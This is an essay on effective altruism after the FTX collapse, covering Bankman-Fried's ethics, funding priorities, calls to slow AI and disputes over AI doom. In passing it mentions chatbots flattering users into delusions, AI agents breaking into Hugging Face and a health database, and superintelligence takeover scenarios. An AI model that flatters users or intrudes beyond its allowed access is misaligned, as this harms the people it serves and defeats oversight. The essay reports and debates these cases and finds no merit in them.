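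He would not give up the ideal itself. He thought that looking for the way to do the most good with what one has is much better than just trying to do some good, and that a moderate person gets most of the benefit. He added that moderation is probably also how to do the most good in the end. But if that is the reason for moderation, the problem returns, because someone who expects to do more good without moderation has no reason to be moderate. Karnofsky gives a firmer answer in the essay, where he says that honesty is also good in itself and that he would have trouble being comfortable with an argument against it even if the reasoning seemed sound.

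Within a few months of the collapse, he wrote that he would now make the essay's section on avoiding the dangers much less reassuring. He also hoped to set out a detailed case against "hard-core utilitarianism", because he didn't think leaders could change what effective altruists value just by announcing that they wanted to.

### What Bankman-Fried believed

In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried whether he would play a game with a 51 percent chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49 percent chance of making everything disappear, and whether he would keep playing, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried said yes, with a small caveat. Each round raises the expected value by 2 percent, so ten rounds raise it by about 22 percent, but the chance that anything is left by then is about one in 840.

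The philosopher Avram Hiller, commenting on the Daily Nous post, thinks the exchange foreshadowed the disaster. Classical utilitarians are neutral about risk, don't discount very small probabilities, and give no extra weight to people they have a special relationship with, such as their own customers. Hiller adds that Bankman-Fried had given FTX about a 20 percent chance of success and thought it worth trying anyway.

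An appetite for risk explains only part of what happened. A founder can leave a safe job for a 20 percent chance of a fortune without wronging anyone. To gamble with customers' deposits, Bankman-Fried also had to think that betraying their trust was acceptable if enough was at stake, or not care whether it was.

The best-known evidence on whether Sam Bankman-Fried was sincere about effective altruism is his exchange of messages with Kelsey Piper, days after FTX's bankruptcy. Piper asked whether "the ethics stuff" had been mostly a front, and he answered yes, more or less. Many readers took this as proof that his effective altruism was a sham. The philosopher Eden Lin pointed out that Piper had just reminded him of an earlier conversation in which he said one shouldn't do unethical things for the greater good, and Lin thinks that answer was the front. If so, Bankman-Fried believed in utilitarianism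 but only pretended to accept limits on it, which helps Samuel's case and hurts MacAskill's. Joseph Rachiele thinks Bankman-Fried was retracting only his claim that running a harmful business makes philanthropy harder because partners stay away. The messages are short enough to support either reading.

Other evidence is mixed. MacAskill, who returned to the subject at length in April 2024 on podcasts including Clearer Thinking, has noted that Bankman-Fried once commented approvingly on an article about side constraints, things one may not do even for a good end. But in May 2012 Bankman-Fried had written about the idea of stealing to give. At his trial Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda, testified that he rejected utilitarian justifications for rules against lying and stealing, and thought the only rule that mattered was to maximise utility. Ellison had pleaded guilty and was cooperating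 with prosecutors, so she had reasons to shift the blame, but her account fits what he had told Cowen.

He may not have learned any of this from effective altruists, since he wrote about stealing to give in the same year that he met MacAskill. Teddy Schleifer, a journalist who interviewed him after the collapse, reminded him that his mother had called him a "take-no-prisoners utilitarian" and asked whether his good intentions were therefore irrelevant. He agreed that they were, except insofar as intentions help to predict the future.

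### The people who walked out

Some effective altruists argued on the EA Forum that the movement had mattered little to FTX. This is plausible for the exchange at its height, when its customers wanted to trade crypto and its investors wanted a return, but not for the beginning. Nishad Singh, FTX's director of engineering, said that Alameda "couldn't have taken off without EA", because all its first employees and all its funding came from the movement.

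Alameda started in late 2017, and about half the staff quit in early 2018, according to West (2023), in *Some Comments on the Recent FTX TIME Article*. West was one of them and considered the firm a failure at the time. West was responding to a report in TIME magazine that the movement's leaders had received repeated warnings about Bankman-Fried years before the collapse. Young (2023), in *Time Article Discussion*, opened the report to debate on the EA Forum. The warnings from 2018 were about Bankman-Fried and how he ran a company. They can't have been about FTX's deposits, since FTX did not open until 2019. The New Yorker's *Sam Bankman-Fried, Effective Altruism, and the Question of Complicity* similarly argues that the leaders could not have known of the fraud but had every incentive to ignore warnings. Karnofsky later admitted that he had had some concerns about Bankman-Fried and FTX,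 but had not considered them his responsibility because Open Philanthropy had no formal relationship with either.

In his article of 12 December 2022, Matthews put most of the blame on a "deeply immature and myopic" culture that had enabled Bankman-Fried and Ellison. He said the problem was not earning to give, billionaires' money or longtermism as such. He wanted the movement to build "much stronger guardrails" and copy the habits of older philanthropic institutions. Yet Vox ran the article under a subheading that blamed "profound philosophical errors". The two diagnoses are closer than they look, because boards, auditors and conflict-of-interest rules guard against failures of judgement, and people who believe their calculations beat common sense are likely to see less need for them.

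### Telling the explanations apart

If the philosophy was at fault, there might be records from before the collapse in which Bankman-Fried weighed his customers' losses against the good he meant to do. Ellison's testimony comes closest, but it describes his general outlook, not a calculation about deposits. If governance was at fault, crypto firms with equally weak controls should have failed in similar ways whatever their founders believed about ethics, and a movement with ordinary checks on its donors should have kept its distance from him after 2018. If he was simply dishonest, he would have told lies that served only his own comfort or reputation.

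Where the money went is weaker evidence of Sam Bankman-Fried's motives than it might seem. The grants his Future Fund committed in 2022 came to about 2 percent of the lowest estimate of the loss, which seems to count against the idea that he stole in order to give. But a sincere utilitarian might also have used deposits to cover Alameda's losses, to save a company he expected to yield billions for good causes later.

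One case can't settle whether a belief in maximising makes fraud more common. Many fraudsters have never heard of expected value, and nearly everyone who took the movement's advice to earn and donate has stolen nothing. Karnofsky's argument is about rates, so testing it would mean comparing many effective altruists with similar people outside the movement. In 2022 he guessed that the problems he feared were no more common among effective altruists than in comparable communities, but neither he nor Samuel had data. Her first reason still holds because it never depended on Bankman-Fried's motives. Karnofsky had found the danger in the idea itself while FTX still looked like a success. Her second reason depends more on the facts, since if Bankman-Fried was simply a crook, stronger warnings against using bad means would have made no difference to him.

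Eric Schliesser, a philosopher in Amsterdam, suspects that insiders will never reach Samuel's conclusion. When utilitarian projects go wrong, he writes, utilitarians blame misguided practitioners or the wrong version of the theory, and do not ask whether something in how people apply it in practice causes the trouble. Daily Nous replies that crude versions of every moral theory do damage, and that nobody expects believers to give up God because of the crusades. This is a good defence of utilitarianism as a theory, but a weaker one of a movement that exists to get people to act on such ideas, where it matters which version they take away.

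### Reforms and later verdicts

Most of the changes that followed were to governance. Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, agreed to pay FTX's bankruptcy estate about $27 million, the amount it had received from FTX in 2022, and began turning its projects into separate organisations. A law firm it hired found no evidence that its staff or trustees had known of the fraud. The local group in Munich put itself under a board. Karnofsky said Open Philanthropy would give more weight to vague misgivings before acting and might become more conservative about whom it funded. He now saw less value in recruiting people into the movement, since one of its biggest apparent successes had turned out to be a disaster.

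Effective altruists have done less about the philosophy. In April 2024 a member complained on the EA Forum that the movement still hadn't had a large reckoning with its indirect part in the crime. That August the Centre for Effective Altruism announced that it would continue its "principles-first" approach, building the community around general ideas instead of particular causes. That may be the right decision, but it leaves the question Samuel raised in 2022 largely unanswered.

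Carleton University's *Questioning the philosophical foundations of Effective Altruism* quotes Erik Hoel, who wrote soon after the collapse that if barely anyone used the term "effective altruism" in a decade, it would be because of Bankman-Fried. Four years on, the name is still in use and members still disagree about him. In a 2025 podcast, Austin Chen of Manifund, a charitable funding platform, argued that people had been unwise to demonise Bankman-Fried and that he should be free and back at work, but Chen persuaded neither host. Karnofsky's essay has held up better than the reassurances in it. Writers on the forum cited it in February 2026, in a post on the long-term risks of ideological fanaticism, and again in April, in one called "Giving up on EA after 13 years".

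## Who sets the priorities for AI safety

Samuel ends her 2022 article by arguing that dividing resources between people alive now and people who may live later is a political decision, so a few philosophers and donors shouldn't make it. That complaint would stand even if every objection to strong longtermism failed. Each person can decide how far to follow longtermist reasoning, but someone also decides for humanity as a whole, and she writes that typically "whoever's got the power gets to choose". In 2022 MacAskill was both promoting longtermism and helping to decide where Bankman-Fried's Future Fund sent its money.

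Donors who buy bednets with their own money don't seem to need public approval, because a family can refuse a bednet. But some AI safety money goes into shaping laws, research agendas and the conduct of companies whose products everyone will have to live with. Samuel doesn't draw this distinction, and her argument is stronger with it.

### Splitting the budget

Open Philanthropy had hundreds of millions of dollars to give away and no agreed way of comparing its causes, so it asked Ajeya Cotra to think through how to compare them. Cotra had joined the movement in college because she cared about global poverty, and she told Samuel that the case for putting future people first had left her feeling "a little bit bullied".

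The answer was worldview diversification, in which a funder splits its charitable budget among moral outlooks in proportion to how plausible it finds each one. Cotra described three outlooks to Samuel: one focused on people alive now or soon, one that also includes animals, and longtermism. After dividing the money, the funder moves some towards unusually good opportunities, then gives a bonus to longtermism, the outlook under which the most is at stake.

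Suppose a foundation has $100 million to spend. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| | People now | People and animals now | Longtermism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Good done per $1 million, if the outlook is right | 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Expected good per $1 million | 0.5 | 2 | 300 |
| Budget by expected value alone | $0 | $0 | $100 million |
| Budget by credence | $50 million | $20 million | $30 million |
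| After moving $5 million to a promising animal campaign | $45 million | $25 million | $30 million |
| After a $10 million bonus for high stakes | $40 million | $20 million | $40 million |

If the foundation went by expected value alone, it would give all its money to longtermist causes, even if it thought longtermism only 1 percent likely to be right (assuming the last million does as much good as the first). Worldview diversification avoids this by not putting the 1, the 10 and the 1,000 on a single scale.

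The bonus is the weakest part of the method. If the foundation made it proportional to the claimed stakes, longtermism would again take up nearly the whole budget. The foundation would have to choose any smaller bonus by judgement, because the method provides no way to determine its size.

Samuel prefers the approach to pure expected value, but asks who decides which worldviews to admit and how much credence each deserves. In the example, ten points of credence are worth $10 million, and a worldview that isn't on the list gets nothing. The list leaves out, for example, the view that rich countries owe poor ones reparations and the view that the recipients of aid should control it.

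### Cremer's proposals

Carla Zoe Cremer had raised the same problem in *Democratising Risk*, a paper she wrote with Luke Kemp. They object to tying the study of threats to all humanity to a "niche belief system" championed by a powerful, unrepresentative minority. Cremer told Samuel that effective altruists have worked out how to have impact but don't see that whether it is good in the long run depends on politics.

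Samuel wants bottom-up control over how funders distribute money, and funding for work that criticizes the orthodox view. Otherwise, people who doubt that view may keep quiet, because the thinkers they would offend can also withhold grants and jobs. She also suggests citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected people hear the facts, debate and reach a decision, as some countries have done on abortion and climate policy. She argues that broader participation is fairer to everyone the decisions affect, and that a varied group will notice things a small elite misses.

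Samuel gives the Future Fund some credit for its regranting program. In February 2022, the fund began giving individuals budgets of between $250,000 and a few million dollars to regrant as they saw fit, and they had given out more than $130 million by that September. But the program, which ended when FTX collapsed, was closer to delegation than to democracy because the fund vetted those individuals itself.

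The assemblies face a harder problem, because future people can't attend. Samuel complains in the same article that elected governments set policy using a discount rate that gives future people less value. She also repeats Toby Ord's observation that the international body against biological weapons has a smaller budget than an average McDonald's. If voters are that short-sighted, more democratic control might mean less money for the future, including for the modest precautions a weak longtermist wants. Samuel could answer that an assembly has more time to think than an electorate, or that public officials can speak for the unborn, as the future generations commissioner does in Wales.

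Richard Chappell, a philosopher who has defended effective altruism against political critics, replies that its central commitment is to helping others effectively, which leaves open what kind of politics does that best. If a critic can show that political reform does more good than bednets, effective altruists have a reason to support reform. This is a good answer to people who think the movement backs the wrong causes, but it doesn't really answer Cremer, whose complaint is about who gets to judge whether reform does more good. Still, her proposals need a similar defence. An assembly would be fairer than a foundation even if it chose worse, but it isn't obvious that someone dying of malaria should prefer it.

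### Slowing down

Samuel does take the possibility of extinction from AI seriously. In *The case for slowing down AI*, published in March 2023, she calls it speculative but not out of the question, and cites a survey in which nearly half of the machine-learning researchers who responded saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. Researchers who fear AI often build it anyway to study how it fails. Samuel points out that we could just not build the "doom machine", or at least build it more slowly.

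Samuel answers three objections, with help from Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts. The first is that technology can't be stopped. Grace points out that hardly any country pursues human cloning, though it would be economically valuable. The second is the fear of losing a race with China. Grace replies that winning with unsafe AI is worse than losing to a rival whose AI is safe. And if the United States would slow down were it not for China, China could propose that both countries do so. The third is that researchers need more advanced systems to learn how to make AI safe. Cotra told Samuel she would have had more sympathy for that argument ten years earlier, before there were large language models to study.

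Cotra's ideal was to stop making AI more powerful for five to ten years, do as much safety research as possible, take a small step forward and then wait again. She didn't favour one long pause because, if capabilities research stopped for 18 years while computers kept improving, restarting it might cause a more violent jump than the one the pause had prevented.

Samuel also links the distant danger of superintelligence to a present one. Amazon's hiring algorithm learned to prefer the sort of applicants the company had usually hired, and so rejected women. It did what its makers had asked for but not what they presumably wanted, and the worry is that a superintelligence would do the same. A slowdown would therefore help both people concerned about present harms and people concerned about distant ones, who are usually at odds. Samuel wrote that the idea of a slowdown was practically taboo in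 the tech industry. That has changed, and by October 2026 Singer could cite leaders of AI labs calling for a "pacing of the frontier".

### Salvation and doom

Six months later Samuel, a former religion editor, compared Silicon Valley's hopes for AI with religion. Technologists talk of uploading their minds and living for ever, and of a machine that judges with certainty what is best. They also talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system as capable as a person across many kinds of problem, as bringing salvation if it goes well and doom if it doesn't. Mind Matters' *AI as Refashioned Religion* (2023) discusses her account of medieval Catholicism, when the Church did much to spread mills, clocks and later the printing press. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had made a similar comparison, attributing some of the enthusiasm for AGI to "misplaced religious impulses".

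Samuel also likens effective altruism to a religion, with a shared vision of the moral life, a hierarchy of "prophet-leaders", canonical texts, holidays, rituals, tithing and a taste for asceticism. Some of these features are hardly faults, since the tithing pays for bednets. The hierarchy matters more for her argument about power, because people who regard a leader as a prophet are less likely to tell him that his priorities are wrong.

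Samuel summarizes the technologists' creed in a short argument, which Christianity Today reprints: life as we know it may end soon, so we need to bet on something that can save us, and because the stakes are so high, we should go all in. The argument is flawed because someone who thinks AI may end the world has at least as good a reason to stop building it. Samuel had made this point herself in March.

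That hole also makes it harder to treat everyone who talks about superintelligence as a follower of one faith. According to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), the philosopher Émile P. Torres sees AI's prophets of doom and its enthusiasts as rival sects of a single futuristic faith. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, whose title refers to Torres's acronym for that faith, grants that many people in Silicon Valley share assumptions they no longer notice. But it compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who also share assumptions even though it matters a great deal which party wins.

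A belief can resemble religion and still be true. A geologist's prediction that a volcano will destroy a city sounds like scripture, but it may be correct. The comparison with religion can explain why people might want to believe in AI salvation or doom. That is a reason to check their evidence carefully, but the comparison can't replace the check. Some of the older warnings have proved fairly accurate. Effective altruists said a decade ago that AI systems might not do as we wish, and Singer cites the recent break-ins by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and at an Australian health database. These incidents support the general warning, though they are far less serious than extinction.

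The comparison is more useful as a warning about how people behave. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist whom Samuel interviewed, says in Queen Mary University of London's *Silicon Valley's vision for AI?* that holding something sacred can enable harm, because people will do terrible things for it. That danger exists whether or not the prophecy comes true.

### The rabbit and the duck

In 2025 Samuel wrote about Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky put the chance that superintelligence would kill us all at 99.5 percent, and Soares told her it was above 95 percent. They argue that companies grow modern AI systems from enormous amounts of text, rather than designing them part by part like a television, and that nobody understands the result well enough to steer it. Samuel mentions chatbots that flatter some users into delusions, though nobody trained them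 to do this and companies have struggled to prevent it.

She found much of this alarmingly compelling. But when she read people who think AI is a normal technology, like electricity, that society can adapt to with research and regulation, she found them compelling too. She compares the experience to looking at the drawing that can be seen as a rabbit or a duck but never both at once. She trained in philosophy and usually finds it easy to weigh arguments against each other, but here she couldn't. She concluded that these were two different worldviews. Each was an interlocking set of assumptions, values, and ways of reading evidence and making predictions, and any of these might be faulty without an outsider noticing.

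The headline, *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview*, goes further than that, but Yudkowsky and Soares plainly are making an argument. Lawfare's reviewer treats it as one, calling their thesis unproven because it hinges on three open questions. Samuel's suspicion about hidden values does little to weaken that argument. Yudkowsky told her he wants superintelligence eventually, so that humanity can colonise the galaxies, but the claim that superintelligence would kill us doesn't depend on that wish. A reader who doesn't share it has even less reason to build superintelligence.

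The label better fits the other camp, whose best-known statement is *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. In it, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say that they are stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition, and that they haven't tried to answer the case for superintelligence point by point.

Olvera offers some support from inside the movement for the point about selling. After many conversations, she suspects that more of the people who sound certain of doom see a real but smaller chance of it and express certainty to spur action. She also notes that MacAskill found the book disappointing.

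Samuel asks whether we need a different story altogether. One candidate comes from *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, in which the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts the sudden takeover that most people discuss with smaller, connected disruptions that accumulate and gradually cross critical thresholds. The gradual scenario is closer to how many people in AI safety already talk. When Olvera asks people she knows about doom, they bring up power grids, nuclear weapons, bioweapons or the health of democracy.

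Whether we expect doom or normality from AI affects what we should do, and we can't use worldview diversification to choose between them. A foundation that is unsure can fund both camps, but the world can't half-build a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop all work on superintelligence, if necessary by bombing data centres, while the other camp wants to regulate and adapt. Only one camp can get its way, and a funder's credences are a poor way to decide which.

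### If the danger is near

Cotra argues that one needn't be much of a longtermist to worry about AI, but this depends on when the danger arrives. She told Samuel in 2022 that AGI could come as soon as 2040, which would threaten people already alive.

Four years later, according to Singer, people who design AI were warning that it might become smarter than us and wipe us out. Olvera describes those who put the chance of extinction above 50 percent as a loud minority, even within AI safety. Cotra's point holds even if the chance is much smaller. If AGI arrives near the date she gives, most of today's children will probably live to see it.

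A danger that close makes worldview diversification less protective of the poor. In the invented example, $40 million was set aside for people alive now. If AI might kill many of those people, a funder can argue that AI safety should also be eligible for that money, and on the 5 percent estimate that MacAskill took from AI researchers, it would rank above bednets. Dividing the budget was meant to keep the interests of future people from outweighing those of present people, but it doesn't stop AI safety from displacing other work that helps present people.

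### Has the money drained away?

In 2022 effective altruists still spent most of their money on near-termist causes, but Samuel thought it reasonable to worry about how much longtermism might divert. Instead, the first big change was the collapse of FTX two months later, which wiped out money largely meant for longtermist projects. The movement lost whatever part of its $26.6 billion had depended on Bankman-Fried's fortune.

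AI safety has grown all the same. Olvera describes a small technical field that became big and well funded, with its own training programmes and many recruits who care about AI but not particularly about effective altruism. She thinks it is turning into a separate movement. This bears on Samuel's worry, because near-termist causes can get a smaller share of the money without getting less money. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a funder spends $500 million a year, with a fifth going to AI safety and the rest to near-termist causes. If its budget doubles and the AI share rises to two fifths, near-termist giving goes up from $400 million to $600 million. Samuel's fear would come true only if the poor got less than they would have otherwise.

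The movement's defenders offer less evidence on that question than they seem to. Olvera lists what effective altruists have paid for, including the final trial of a cheap malaria vaccine and work by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) to get lead out of paint. Singer cites the $1.4 billion that effective altruists have directed to GiveWell's charities. These are running totals, which can only go up, so we can't tell from them whether this year's giving is higher or lower than in 2022. But they show that the older causes are a large part of what the movement has achieved.

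Samuel's article contains two small examples of support moving away from the poor. Greaves supports longtermist causes instead of charities for the homeless, and Cotra joined effective altruism because of global poverty but now works on AI. Careers may have shifted more than money has. But the Trump administration's cuts to foreign aid are a bigger concern for anyone worried about the world's poor in 2026. Singer says the cuts have probably caused hundreds of thousands of preventable deaths, which is the same order of magnitude as all the lives that GiveWell's charities are expected to save.

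The movement's next large sum may come from an AI company. In September 2026, Torres predicted in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* that Anthropic's stock-market flotation would bring effective altruism billions of dollars. Torres considers the movement a "dangerous cult", a much harsher verdict than Samuel's, but the prediction about money is plausible. For illustration, if investors valued Anthropic at $1.75 trillion and the owners of 1 percent of the company gave away their shares, the gift would be worth $17.5 billion, about two thirds of all the money behind the movement in 2022.

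That money wouldn't come out of malaria funding, since it wouldn't exist without AI, but it would make Samuel's question about power more pressing. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and that humanists should take the lead. A donor whose fortune is in Anthropic shares may sincerely want AI to be safe, but has a conflict of interest when a safety group calls for Anthropic to stop work, because stopping would make the donor poorer.

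Gifts on that scale would also invite the criticism that the movement mostly pays its own members. That criticism is hard to make of bednets, which go to children in malarial countries, but it is stronger against grants for AI safety research and training, where the applicants, the reviewers and the first people to benefit often know one another. Cremer's fund for critics would be an inexpensive remedy, and it is the only one of her proposals that a single large donor could adopt right away.

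### The government joins in

Until recently, most critics of effective altruism were academics, journalists and former members, but in September 2026 the US government joined them. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports that the Trump administration attacked the movement for promoting AI "doom", and that critics of the attack called it a distraction from growing public concern about the technology. According to Singer, an internal White House memo accused effective altruists of "putting shrimp over families".

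Singer's reply in October relies heavily on popularity. He says that most people familiar with the movement's ideas support it, while the president's approval rating is dismal. That isn't a strong argument, because people who take the trouble to learn about a movement may be inclined to like it, and a majority can be wrong. He also reports that more than two thirds of Americans say they are concerned about how fast AI is developing, which is more relevant to Samuel's question.

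Cremer and Kemp worried about a minority imposing its niche beliefs on everybody else. That minority and the public now seem to want something similar on the pace of AI, though for different reasons, with the public fearing for jobs and the minority concerned about vast numbers of future people. The elected government disagrees with both. A citizens' assembly on AI might well ask for something closer to what Samuel proposed in 2023 than to anything the White House plans.
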